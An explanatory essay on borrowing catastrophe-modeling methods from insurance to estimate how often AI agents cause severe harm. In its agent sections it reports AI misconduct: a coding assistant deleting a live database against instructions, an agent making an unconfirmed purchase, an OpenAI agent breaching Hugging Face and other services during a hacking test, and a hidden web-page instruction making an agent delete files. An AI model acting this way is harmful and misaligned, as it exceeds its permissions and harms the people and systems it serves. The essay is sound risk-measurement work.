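# Using catastrophe-modeling methods to build stress tests for AI agents

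## What a catastrophe model does and what testers of AI agents lack

Catastrophe modeling estimates losses from disasters that are too rare for insurers to learn their cost from experience. A catastrophe model is a computer program that holds thousands of simulated storms, earthquakes or floods, each with an estimated yearly rate, and calculates what each would cost if it struck today's buildings. Insurers use the results to set premiums, decide how much capital to hold and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies. The industry defines a catastrophe mostly by its size. The US firm Property Claim Services, for example, applies the word to an event that causes at least $25 million in insured property losses and affects a significant number of policyholders and insurers, according to *Natural Catastrophe Risk Management and Modelling* (Mitchell-Wallace, Jones and colleagues,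 2017).

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as running code or moving money, with little human supervision. An agent might work for months without incident and then wipe a company's records, and its developers would like to know beforehand how likely that is. Some developers run stress tests, in which they place the agent in a specified situation to see whether it causes serious harm. But they have no established way to choose the situations or to estimate how often each would arise in use, which are problems insurers once had with hurricanes.

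### From past claims to simulated storms

When losses are frequent, as with car accidents, an insurer can set prices by averaging recent years' claims and adjusting for inflation. Until the late 1980s, insurers treated hurricanes in much the same way, using 5 to 25 years of past losses. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) calls that span inadequate for pricing and risk management. A severe storm may strike a given stretch of coast once a century or less often.

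A longer run of claims would not have helped much, because old claims come from a place that has since changed. Karen Clark, who later founded the first catastrophe modeling company, gave an example in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986). The 1906 San Francisco earthquake caused losses of $364 million, or about $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, yet some estimates of the damage from a repeat exceeded $30 billion. Adjusting for inflation does not account for the buildings added since 1906. On the Florida coast, the value of insured property rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993, according to *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998).

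Clark's remedy was to model storms separately from losses. Meteorologists had recorded hurricanes for far longer than insurers had kept usable claims, and a storm's air pressure does not depend on how many houses lie in its path. She fitted probability distributions to the number, location and strength of US storms from 1900 to 1985, and used them to simulate 2,000 years of hurricanes. She then estimated the losses those storms would cause at current property values. For a hypothetical insurer with $7.2 billion of insured property, the average hurricane loss was $9 million a year, and the loss would exceed $118 million in one year out of a hundred. Twenty-five years of claims would be too few to estimate the second figure. *Homeowners Ratemaking Revisited* (Walters and Morin, 1997) later described the same approach, with a century or more of weather records used to estimate how often storms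 come, and recent data on buildings and claims used to estimate how much they cost.

In 1987 Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) and produced her first commercial hurricane model, according to the trade magazine StrategicRisk. Clark told Intelligent Insurer that the industry then thought the largest possible loss was about $7 billion, while her model produced a figure of $60 billion.

Hurricane Andrew struck the coast south of Miami on August 24, 1992. AIR faxed a loss estimate of $13 billion to its 30 or so clients, most of them London reinsurers, and one bet Clark five pounds that losses would not exceed $6 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022). The costliest hurricane until then, Hugo in 1989, had cost insurers about $4 billion, and a common rule of thumb was to double the largest past loss, according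 to The Actuary's *Insights* (2025). Andrew's insured losses came to $15.5 billion.

AIR's estimate was about 16% too low, which is close, but one storm is a weak test of a model. Clark had warned in 1986 that a single event involves too much chance for modeled and actual losses to match exactly. AIR also took Andrew's track and strength as given, so the estimate tested the steps from wind to dollar losses but not whether the model had the right yearly rate for storms of that kind. Andrew did discredit the older thinking, under which many weather experts had put losses from the worst possible US hurricane below $10 billion.

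The storm directly caused nine insurers to become insolvent. Eight were Florida companies, each with a surplus (its assets beyond what it owed) of between $1.4 million and $4.4 million, as Lecomte and Gahagan report. The failed companies left more than $400 million in unpaid claims to a state guaranty fund. The fund raises money by charging the surviving insurers, and at its legal maximum it could collect only about $70 million. Florida raised the charge, which caused a tenth insurer to fail. Verisk, the company that now owns AIR, counts 11 failures in all. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one cause will produce many losses at once. A company that could easily pay for any one ruined house then has to pay for thousands in the same week.

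Insurers widely adopted catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew, and the models' basic structure has not changed since, according to Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022). But later storms, including Katrina, exposed gaps in what the models covered.

### The parts of a model

The calculation starts with the event set, a list of simulated events that modelers build from historical records and physical science. They give each event a yearly rate and physical characteristics, which for a hurricane include its central pressure, size, forward speed and track. A typical set covers 10,000 simulated years. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, a guide from a non-profit that runs an open platform for such models, explains that these are 10,000 versions of a year under present conditions, not a reconstruction of the past 10,000 years.

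The hazard module calculates each event's strength at every place it touches. For a windstorm, the result might be a map of the strongest three-second gust at each point on a grid, which modelers call the event's footprint. The calculation includes local conditions, such as rough ground that slows the wind or soft soil that amplifies an earthquake's shaking.

Exposure is the inventory of what the event could damage. The insurer supplies it from its policies, listing each building's location, materials, age, height and replacement cost.

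The vulnerability module combines the footprint with the inventory. It uses curves that relate the strength of the hazard to a damage ratio, which is the cost of repair divided by the cost of rebuilding. Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* gives the example of 50% damage at sustained winds of 150 kilometers an hour. Two buildings of the same design on the same street can suffer very different damage, so the module produces a range of possible damage around each average. Krebs (2016), then a risk manager at the insurer Chubb, wrote in *What Is a CAT Model?* that vulnerability may be both the most uncertain and the most influential part of a model.

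The last step applies the financial terms, which set how much of the damage each party pays for. The policyholder pays the deductible, the insurer pays the rest up to the policy's limit, and a reinsurer may cover part of the insurer's share.

In an invented example, a house would cost $200,000 to rebuild, and one simulated storm has a yearly rate of 0.01. The footprint gives winds of 150 kilometers an hour at the house. At that speed, the curve gives 50% damage, or $100,000. After a deductible of $4,000, the insurer owes $96,000. The program repeats this for every insured building, adds up the losses to get the storm's total, and then moves to the next storm. The output is an event loss table, in which each row lists an event, its yearly rate and its loss.

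Keeping the parts separate lets a modeler change one without changing the others. Clark (1992) used this separation in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* to argue that Andrew should have surprised nobody. By her account, its winds were nearly identical to those of Hugo, which had hit South Carolina near Charleston. The Miami area had nearly four times Charleston's population, and Andrew's insured loss was nearly four times Hugo's. The match is partly luck, since Verisk now places Andrew in Category 5, one class above the one Clark gave it, and poor compliance with building codes made the damage in Florida worse. But her main point still holds that a storm much like one insurers had already seen could break the loss record by hitting a richer area.

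### A four-event example

Real event sets have tens of thousands of rows, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. The rates and losses below are invented, and losses are in millions of dollars.

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Yearly rate of a loss this large or larger | Return period (years) | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.154 | 6.5 | 14.3% |
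| B | 0.04 | 50 | 2 | 0.054 | 18.5 | 5.3% |
| C | 0.01 | 200 | 2 | 0.014 | 71 | 1.4% |
| D | 0.004 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.004 | 250 | 0.4% |

The average annual loss is each event's yearly rate times its loss, summed over all events. Homer and Li (2017) give this formula for event loss tables in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*. Here the sum is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 million dollars. An insurer that collected $9 million a year for this risk would break even, before expenses, over a very long time. Event D, which happens once in 250 years on average, accounts for $4 million of the total.

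A company that relied on its own claims would probably miss event D's contribution to the average annual loss, because event D has about a 90% chance of not occurring in a given 25 years. The other three events cause an average loss of 5 a year, and a premium based on them alone would be 44% too low. The rarest event's share of the average loss depends on each event's probability and loss. In a five-event table in *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), the rarest event accounts for only $45,000 of an average annual loss of $278,000, about 16%.

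To find how often losses reach some level, add the rates of all events with losses at or above it. Losses of 200 or more come from events C and D, so their rate is 0.01 + 0.004 = 0.014 a year. The return period is one divided by that rate, about 71 years. Krebs explains that a 100-year loss has a 1% chance of occurring this year and another 1% chance next year. People often misread a return period of 71 years as meaning that such a loss arrives every 71 years, or that after a recent one the next is decades away. In the example, a loss of 200 or more has a 13% chance of occurring within ten years and a 37% chance of not occurring in 71 years.

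The last column gives the exceedance probability, the chance that at least one event in a year causes a loss at or above the stated level. If events occur independently, a total rate of λ such events a year gives a probability of 1 − e^(−λ), which is almost equal to λ when λ is small. The gap widens as events become more frequent, because a probability can't exceed 1. A rate of 2 a year, for example, gives a probability of about 0.86.

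An exceedance curve plots these figures, with the size of the loss along the bottom and the yearly probability up the side. For the four events, the curve is a staircase. It stays at 14.3% until the loss reaches 10, then drops to 5.3% until 50, 1.4% until 200, and 0.4% until 1,000, where it falls to zero. With thousands of events, the steps merge into a smooth line that falls steeply at first and then flattens into a long tail on the right. Insurers care most about the tail because it contains the losses that could bankrupt them.

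Curves for different dangers can't simply be added together, as averages can. In a worked portfolio of Florida homes from the American Academy of Actuaries, the 100-year losses for hurricane wind, inland flood, storm surge and tornadoes sum to $1,651 million, but the 100-year loss for all four together is $1,458 million, because the bad years for each rarely coincide. Whoever builds a yearly curve also has to specify whether it measures the loss from the largest single event in a year or the total from all events. Homer and Li draw this distinction, and the two measures differ when several losses can fall in the same year.

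Event D's rate is the least certain number in the table and one of the most important. If the true rate were 0.008 instead of 0.004, the average annual loss would be 13 instead of 9. Even a record as long as Clark's 86 years would do little to show which rate is right, because it would contain no such event 71% of the time at the lower rate and 50% of the time at the higher. Modelers therefore need physics, or other evidence beyond the count of past events, to choose between the two rates.

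### What testers of AI agents measure

Developers mostly evaluate agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one, and report the average share of tasks the agent completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that this average treats a formatting mistake and the deletion of files as the same failure. Suppose two agents each complete 950 of 1,000 tasks. If one returns badly formatted answers on the other 50, and the second does so on 49 but erases a customer database on the fiftieth, both score 95%. Rabanser and colleagues cite serious failures in actual use, including a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

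Rabanser and colleagues instead propose twelve measures, including whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs and how severe its failures are. They applied the measures to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while capability rose. Their safety score is one minus the product of the chance that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. That product has the same form as average annual loss, but it applies per task rather than per year. Severity also has only three grades, worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest. In the four-event table, the largest loss is a hundred times the smallest, and the tail accounts for nearly half the total. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in would hide rare, severe harm. They contrast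 agent testing with aviation, where the US regulator's target is a rate of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Red teaming comes closer to the tail, because testers deliberately try to make a system behave incorrectly or harmfully, and a good team can find failures that no benchmark contains. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the practice has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for assessment. Its usual statistic, the share of attacks that succeed, is also hard to interpret, because the denominator is the number of attacks the testers chose to make. A more skilled or more persistent team would get a different figure from the same agent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that the conditions for comparing this share across systems are rarely met.

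Testers could measure an attack's success rate perfectly and still not know the yearly rate of failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that makes a language model fail does not establish how often the failure occurs. For an agent, the yearly rate is the product of three numbers: how many tasks it performs in a year, what share of them contain the dangerous situation, and how often it fails in that situation. Suppose a company gives its agent a million tasks a year, and red teamers find that a hidden instruction on a web page makes it delete files in 2% of attempts. If one task in 100,000 leads to such a page, the agent will meet ten of them a year and delete files about once in five years. If one task in ten million does, the return period is 500 years. The two cases differ only in the reference distribution, the mix of situations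 that the agent meets in use, which red teamers do not usually measure.

Some agent tests report a "catastrophic event rate", which the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines as the rate of severe harm per test episode. To turn this into a yearly rate, a company would have to know how many episodes its agent runs in a year, and the test episodes would have to resemble the real ones. But designers usually make stress tests harder than ordinary work on purpose.

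The failures that testers measure under chosen conditions therefore give them something like the vulnerability part of a catastrophe model. A company can also list its exposure, meaning the data, money and systems the agent can reach. Testers still lack an event set, which would supply both the missing frequencies and the scenarios nobody has yet thought to test. Hurricane modelers could build theirs because they had decades of storm records and because storms obey physical laws. The Actuary notes that terrorism, lawsuits and the spread of disease are harder to model because they depend on how people think and act. Agents also deal with many people, some of them hostile. Whether testers can still build an event set for an agent depends on how much evidence can take the place of the storm records and the physics.

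## Historical records: disaster catalogs and reports of AI incidents

Modelers build an event set from a catalog of past events. A hurricane catalog lists each storm's position, wind speed and air pressure every few hours, and an earthquake catalog lists each earthquake's date, location, depth and magnitude. The main catalog of Atlantic hurricanes covers more than 150 years, but its landfall records are reliable only for about the last 110 years, according to *Reimagining history* (2017), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modeling company RMS.

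Even 110 years of reliable records give only a rough estimate of how often the rarest storms occur. Lloyd's showed this by assuming that a hurricane model was exactly right and using it to simulate 110 years of storms about 1,000 times. Category 5 storms, the strongest class, made landfall 4.4 times per run on average, but any count from 1 to 10 was consistent with the model at the 95% level. The average annual loss ranged from 69% to 142% of its true value. The real record is equivalent to a single run, and it is impossible to tell from that record alone whether it had unusually few storms or low losses.

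### Filling the gaps in a catalog

Before satellites, a hurricane that stayed at sea was recorded only if a ship encountered it. Researchers estimate how many storms went unrecorded by checking how many modern storm tracks would have missed an earlier year's shipping routes. For earthquakes, they find the year from which the catalog is complete at each magnitude and count only from then on. Suppose a region's catalog covers 125 years and lists 350 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, 300 of them in the last 60 years, when instruments could detect them all. Averaging over the whole catalog gives 2.8 earthquakes a year, which is 44% too low, because the last 60 years average 5 a year.

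For earlier centuries, geologists look for physical traces. When an earthquake raises or lowers the seabed, coral heads near the surface preserve a record of the change in sea level that scientists can date precisely. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) describes how researchers in 1999 used coral off Sumatra to raise the estimated magnitude of an 1833 earthquake from 8.7 or 8.8 to as much as 9.2. In a coastal cave at Sumatra's northern tip, other researchers found deposits from at least 11 tsunamis that struck between 7,400 and 2,900 years ago. The gaps between them averaged about 450 years, but some exceeded 2,000 years, and at other times several tsunamis struck within a century. A written record covering a few hundred years could easily include none of them.

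Old documents also record past disasters, though they rarely give a precise size. Japanese chronicles describe an earthquake and tsunami in 869, and the tsunami left deposits across as many as three prefectures. Participants at a 2007 meeting of engineering geologists suggested that the earthquake's magnitude might have been around 9. Hazard models for the region still used a maximum of 8.2 when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck the same coast in 2011. Later work put the magnitude of the 869 earthquake at 8.6 or more. Woo argues that modelers could have included magnitude 9 as a weighted possibility without first settling the true figure.

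### Who records AI failures

Nobody keeps a comparable catalog for AI agents. The nearest substitutes cover AI systems in general, and each has a different source.

| Record | Who supplies it | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mostly from news stories | Publicly reported incidents | Failures that no journalist or volunteer noticed |
| Company disclosures | AI developers | Banned accounts, removed content, reports to authorities | Most failures inside customers' businesses |
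| Lawsuits | People and companies who sue | Alleged harms with a legal basis | Private settlements and harms that nobody sues over |
| Insurance claims | Policyholders | Losses under cyber and liability policies | Uninsured losses, and often any label identifying AI as the cause |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines the first three of these. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, and the co-authors include employees of insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. For lawsuits, the team used a George Washington University database with 415 entries. After removing four duplicates, they searched the other 411 for terms connected with generative AI and kept 217 cases, of which 173 date from 2023 to 2025. The search terms include the names of training datasets, so a copyright suit over training data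 counts as much as a suit over an agent that destroyed a customer's files.

Insurance claims would be the closest match to the data catastrophe modelers use, because they record each loss in dollars. But most insurance for AI failures is "silent", meaning that older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may pay for these losses without pricing or tracking them separately. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data in a shared database and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. A company whose agent wipes its records now has good reason not to report it, and the number of such failures is unknown.

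### Incidents per unit of use

Road safety officials divide deaths by miles driven, because a rising death toll may only mean more driving. Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent measure for AI. Their incident index combines four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. They divided each series by its 2023 value, where one was available, and averaged the results.

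The usage index works the same way. It combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice, to balance the measures of consumer use. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years.

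But an event set needs yearly rates, and the index of yearly incidents nearly quadrupled. A company that gives its agent 19 times as many tasks can have more failures each year even if each task is much less likely to fail.

The fall in the ratio also depends on which records are included. Leaving out any one series puts the 2025 ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. Leaving out two at a time gives 36 versions, and the ratio falls in 35 of them. It rises sharply in the one that omits both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' disclosures. Trout and colleagues attribute this to missing data for 2023, which is a fair explanation, but it means that the decline can't be confirmed from the companies' own figures. In their only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold,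 so the ratio fell by about an eighth. The combined ratio fell by more than half per year on average. Better detection at OpenAI may account for some of the difference.

Each source has its own bias, and Trout and colleagues list most of them. Greater public interest in AI leads to more news stories per failure, but familiar kinds of failure get less coverage over time. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is the larger effect, which would mean that some of the measured improvement is due to missing reports. Company disclosures inflate the count of harms because they include harms the company prevented. Lawsuits depend on what lawyers think they can win. There are also only three annual data points, and most of the incidents involve consumers, while agents work largely inside businesses. Trout's employer benefits if other insurers come to see agents as insurable, which is another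 reason to treat the 80% figure with caution.

The ratio is least useful for severe failures because it doesn't measure severity. A wrongful-death suit and a copyright suit each add one to the count, so the ratio could improve even if the worst incidents became more serious. Trout and colleagues argue elsewhere in the report that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, citing a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 and wrongful-death cases in 2025.

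A better record of AI incidents would also go out of date, much faster than insurers' old hurricane claims did. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, it grows 64-fold in two years, so an incident from 2024 involved a far less capable agent than those in use today.

### Two events that are hard to classify

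In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, reported a security breach. On July 21 OpenAI said its unreleased models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that the agent had also accessed four other public services, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. The activity had begun on May 13, and Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*.

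This was an agent failure by almost any definition, since the agent itself broke into systems that belonged to others. Which failure rate it should count toward is less clear. The agent was taking a test that OpenAI had set, so the breach is of little use for estimating failures per customer task. It is more useful for estimating failures per hacking test, a number that only developers could supply. The breach could also count as one event lasting two months or as five events, one for each service. Insurers face the same problem when they decide which losses fall under a single policy limit. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts for AI should state what makes several losses one event.

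Its severity is also unclear. "A third of its systems" is not a dollar figure, and it describes the victim as much as the agent. Agent incidents have no agreed equivalent of a storm's air pressure, which measures strength separately from damage.

The second event is the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The headline of Deutscher's *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (2026), published on October 30, does not mention AI. On November 3 Binance described a long intrusion in which the attackers used a fake job interview and hijacked one of its internal AI tools, as Betz (2026) reported in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026), published on November 5, refers to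 writing software by instructing an AI. Someone who classified incidents by headline would have recorded the theft as an ordinary hack in October and as an AI incident in November.

People planned and carried out this theft, so it was not an agent failure in the way the Hugging Face breach was. But a company that tests its own agents would want to know about it, because a hijacked tool can do harm no matter who directs it. It would be reasonable to count the theft if it would have failed without the AI tool, but judging that takes detailed knowledge of the attack.

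The decision matters because of the theft's size. Adding the $6.34 billion Binance theft to a list of 100 AI incidents that cost $1 million each would raise the average to about $64 million. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Customers may therefore have lost little, but if Binance used its own money, it bore the loss instead. A catalog of agent incidents could record both the total damage and each party's share, as catastrophe models do.

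### Learning from disasters that almost happened

Catalogs usually omit near misses. A standard reference on volcanoes, published in 1994, listed only one event for the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, an eruption in 1630. It omitted well-documented periods of unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, any of which might have led to an eruption. Lloyd's recounts that the volcano's eruption in 1995 surprised many insurers.

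Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeler at RMS and a co-author of the Lloyd's report, proposes to recover such information through downward counterfactuals, which are past events reimagined with one or more details changed so that they turn out worse. People more often imagine how a disaster could have gone better, and such thoughts made up nine out of ten counterfactuals in research Woo cites. In Woo's procedure, a group of analysts starts with a real event and proposes a change that would increase the loss by perhaps 10%. They then look for larger increases until nobody can suggest another plausible one. The changes usually concern the event's timing, energy or location, or the decisions people made in response.

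Woo works through an example that an analyst could have carried out in 1999, after the study of Sumatran coral:

1. Take the 1833 earthquake at the top of its estimated range, magnitude 9.2.
2. Extend the break in the fault to the northwest, where an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 had occurred in 1861.
3. Move the whole break about 1,000 kilometers northwest along the same fault zone.
4. Follow the tsunami from there. In 1833 most of its energy went into the open ocean, but from the new position it would hit southeast India, Sri Lanka and Thailand.
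5. Note that the Indian Ocean has no tsunami warning system, so few people would escape.

On December 26, 2004, a magnitude 9.2 earthquake struck at about that position, and its tsunami killed about 230,000 people. Three months earlier, the US Geological Survey had published a hazard model that allowed for an earthquake of that size there. The model covered only ground shaking and left out tsunamis, which the fourth step would have added.

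An analyst can also estimate the probability of some changes. The 2015 earthquake in Nepal killed about 9,000 people and wrecked about 26,000 classrooms, but it struck on a Saturday, when schools were closed. Woo puts the chance of an earthquake during class time at up to 20% and estimates that more than 25,000 people could have died in the schools. If such an earthquake had a yearly rate of 0.01, one during class time would have a rate of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or once in 500 years. A modeler could add the class-time earthquake to an event set as a separate row.

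The Hugging Face breach was a near miss in the same sense, because it caused a real loss that could have been much larger. The changes below are hypothetical.

| Change | Evidence that would show whether it was possible |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face has to rebuild two-thirds of its systems | Which systems the agent could reach |
| The breach goes unnoticed for another month | How long earlier intrusions went unnoticed |
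| One of the other four services holds medical records | Which other services the agent could reach |
| The agent alters AI models that other companies then download | Whether it could change those files, and how many companies use them |
| OpenAI does not connect the breach with its own test | How OpenAI traced the breach to its models |

The fourth change makes the largest difference, because one failure would harm many companies at once. This is the accumulation risk that ruined insurers in Florida. An analyst in 1999 could judge the Sumatran steps from published geology, but most of the evidence about the breach is in the private records of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

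### Who chooses the changes

Analysts who are free to change any detail can turn almost any incident into a catastrophe. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) was an earlier attempt to apply the method to AI. In its procedure, analysts rate harm from 1 (almost none) to 5 (a threat to humanity's existence) and look for a version of each incident that reaches at least 4 (a lethal risk). They discard the incident if they don't think of a suitable version in time, so the results depend partly on their imagination.

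Woo accepts that analysts differ in this ability, which is one reason to work in groups, and requires every change to be physically plausible. These precautions help, but they don't remove the advantage of hindsight. The five Sumatran steps lead to the 2004 disaster because Woo knew where to stop, and thousands of other sequences lead to disasters that never happened. Woo and Johnson, in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, similarly argue that imagining a worse version of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, in 2015 would have helped the world prepare for COVID-19. In this case, some evidence predates the event, because Lloyd's 2017 report described a more contagious MERS that spread around the world. But many experts already expected some kind of pandemic, so this one success doesn't establish how often the method works.

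A more convincing reply is to apply the same change everywhere and calculate the results with a model. Voit and Heistermann (2024), in *A downward-counterfactual analysis of flash floods in Germany*, took the ten most extreme rainfalls recorded in Germany from 2001 to 2022, moved each one to locations all over the country and simulated the floods. They did not have to choose which towns to threaten. They did choose to assume that any of these storms could occur anywhere in Germany, but other scientists can see and dispute that assumption. Vorogushyn, Han and colleagues (2025), in *It could have been much worse*, shifted rainfall in the same way to study the 2021 flood in the Ahr Valley. That flood was part of Germany's costliest natural disaster, yet a slight shift in the rain could have made it worse, according to EGU (2025), a blog of the European Geosciences Union. A month before the flood,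 similarly extreme rain had fallen east of Berlin and done no damage.

Testers could similarly take one recorded agent failure, such as a deleted database, and replay it in a safe copy of the company's network, targeting each system the agent can reach in turn. They could also repeat the runs to see how often the failure recurs, which is impossible with a real earthquake. But they would be choosing from the failures that somebody happened to report, whereas Voit and Heistermann could identify the ten most extreme rainfalls because radar had measured rain across the whole country, including storms that did no harm.

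## Simulation: how thousands of storms and earthquakes are made from a short record

Voit and Heistermann moved recorded rainstorms around Germany without making any of them stronger. An event set also needs storms stronger than those on record, because the strongest storms do most of the damage. Hurricanes of Category 3 and above make up 13% of those that come ashore but cause more than 90% of the damage, according to Ravela and Emanuel (2009) in *Quantifying Wind Risk*. Modelers create the missing storms by splitting recorded ones into short steps, fitting rules that describe each step, and running the rules many times with different random numbers.

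### How STORM builds a cyclone

*Generation of a global synthetic tropical cyclone hazard dataset using STORM* (Bloemendaal, Haigh and colleagues, 2020) describes STORM, an open-source model of tropical cyclones, which are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. The model is based on 2,580 storms from 1980 to 2018 in IBTrACS, a catalog that merges the records of the world's storm warning centers. From those 38 years of records, STORM generates 10,000 years of synthetic storms, about 720,000 in total. Simulating 1,000 years for one ocean basin takes a few hours on a computing cluster.

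For each simulated year, STORM draws the number of storms in a basin from a Poisson distribution. This gives the chance of each possible count k when events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The northern Indian Ocean averages 2.0 storms a year, so about 13.5% of simulated years there have none and 5.3% have five or more. Treating storms as independent is convenient but probably not quite right. The North Atlantic averages 10.8 storms a year, and a Poisson distribution with that average has a standard deviation of 3.3, but the standard deviation of the recorded yearly counts is 3.9. Atlantic storm counts seem to vary more from year to year than independence implies, which matters to an insurer that has to pay for several storms in one year.

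STORM then gives each storm a month and a starting point, and favors the places where recorded storms formed in that month. From there the storm moves in three-hour steps. Its change in longitude depends on the change in the step before:

change in longitude = a₀ + a₁ × (previous change) + random error

Suppose a₀ is −0.05, a₁ is 0.9, and the storm has just moved half a degree west, a change of −0.5. The rule gives −0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.5, so the storm would move another half degree west. With a random error of +0.1, it moves 0.4 degrees west instead. The rule for latitude has an extra term because north–south movement depends on distance from the equator. Two storms that start at the same point soon separate as their random errors add up.

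The storm's strength comes from its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms:

change in pressure = c₀ + c₁ × (previous change) + c₂ × e^(−c₃X) + random error

Here X is the gap between the storm's pressure and the lowest pressure the local conditions could sustain, a limit that meteorologists call the maximum potential intensity. In an invented example, c₀ is 0, c₁ is 0.8, c₂ is 4 and c₃ is 0.1. The limit is 900 hectopascals (normal air pressure at sea level is about 1,013), and the pressure fell by 5 in the last step. At a pressure of 930, X is 30 and the third term adds only 0.2, so the pressure falls by another 3.8. At 905, the same term adds 2.4 and the fall shrinks to 1.6. At 900, it adds 4, which cancels the fall. The term therefore slows a storm's strengthening near the limit, but a random error can still carry the storm slightly past it.

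Warm water fuels cyclones, so the limit depends mainly on the temperature of the sea surface, T, in degrees Celsius:

largest pressure drop = A + B × e^(C(T − 30))

A last formula converts pressure to wind speed. If a storm stays over land for nine hours or more, STORM switches to a decay rule, which reduces 100-knot winds at landfall to about 47 knots after 12 hours, before a correction for how far inland the storm has gone.

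| Part of the storm | What Bloemendaal and colleagues fitted to records |
|---|---|
| Number per year | The average count in each basin |
| Starting point | Counts by month in boxes of 5° × 5° |
| Movement | The coefficients and random errors, for each 5° band of latitude |
| Pressure | The coefficients and random errors, by month and 5° × 5° box |
| Limit on pressure | A, B and C, from the largest pressure drop recorded at each sea temperature |
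| Wind speed | The two constants in wind = a × (pressure drop)^b, by month and basin |

Almost everything in STORM thus comes from the catalog, including most of what looks like physics. Theory explains why a limit exists and sets a floor for it, but the limit's value usually comes from the strongest storms measured at each temperature. If no storm in 38 years came close to what the sea could sustain at 29 degrees, the fitted limit at that temperature will be too weak.

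STORM also keeps each three-hour change in pressure between the 1st and 99th percentiles of recorded changes, so no simulated storm can strengthen faster in a single step than real storms have. A storm stronger than any on record has to come from an unusually long run of ordinary steps over warm water. In the northern Indian Ocean, the record holds only 75 storms, with an average peak wind of 31.6 meters per second, but one 1,000-year run produced storms with winds of around 80 meters per second. Bloemendaal and colleagues attribute these to the warm Bay of Bengal and argue that they are not badly overestimated, since the simulated average peak is close to the recorded one. That match is weak evidence about the strongest storms, and it is partly to be expected because STORM uses the same catalog as input.

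STORM needs enough recorded storms to fit its rules, so Bloemendaal and colleagues left out the South Atlantic, where too few had formed. All 10,000 simulated years also use the average climate of 1980 to 2018, so they don't include climate swings over several decades or further warming.

### Growing storms in a simulated climate

Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that needs far less storm history. Emanuel, Sundararajan and Williams (2008) scatter weak whirls of air, called seeds, at random over the world's oceans in every season. Each seed starts with winds of 12 meters per second. Most soon die out because the water is too cool, the air is too dry, or strong wind shear (a change in wind with height) tears them apart. The few whose winds reach 21 meters per second count as tropical cyclones and make up the event set.

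A surviving storm drifts with the surrounding winds. Lin, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Source, Physics-Based, Tropical Cyclone Downscaling Model with Intensity-Dependent Steering*, give the rule in their public version of the method:

storm velocity = (1 − α) × (wind high up) + α × (wind low down) + a small drift toward the pole and west

Earlier versions fixed α at 0.8. Lin and colleagues removed each recorded storm's own winds from weather data, compared the storm's movement with the remaining winds, and found that α should fall from 0.78 in weak storms to 0.59 in strong ones. Strong storms are taller, so winds higher in the atmosphere steer them. The change alters the paths of the most dangerous storms but hardly affects average statistics, because most storms never become strong.

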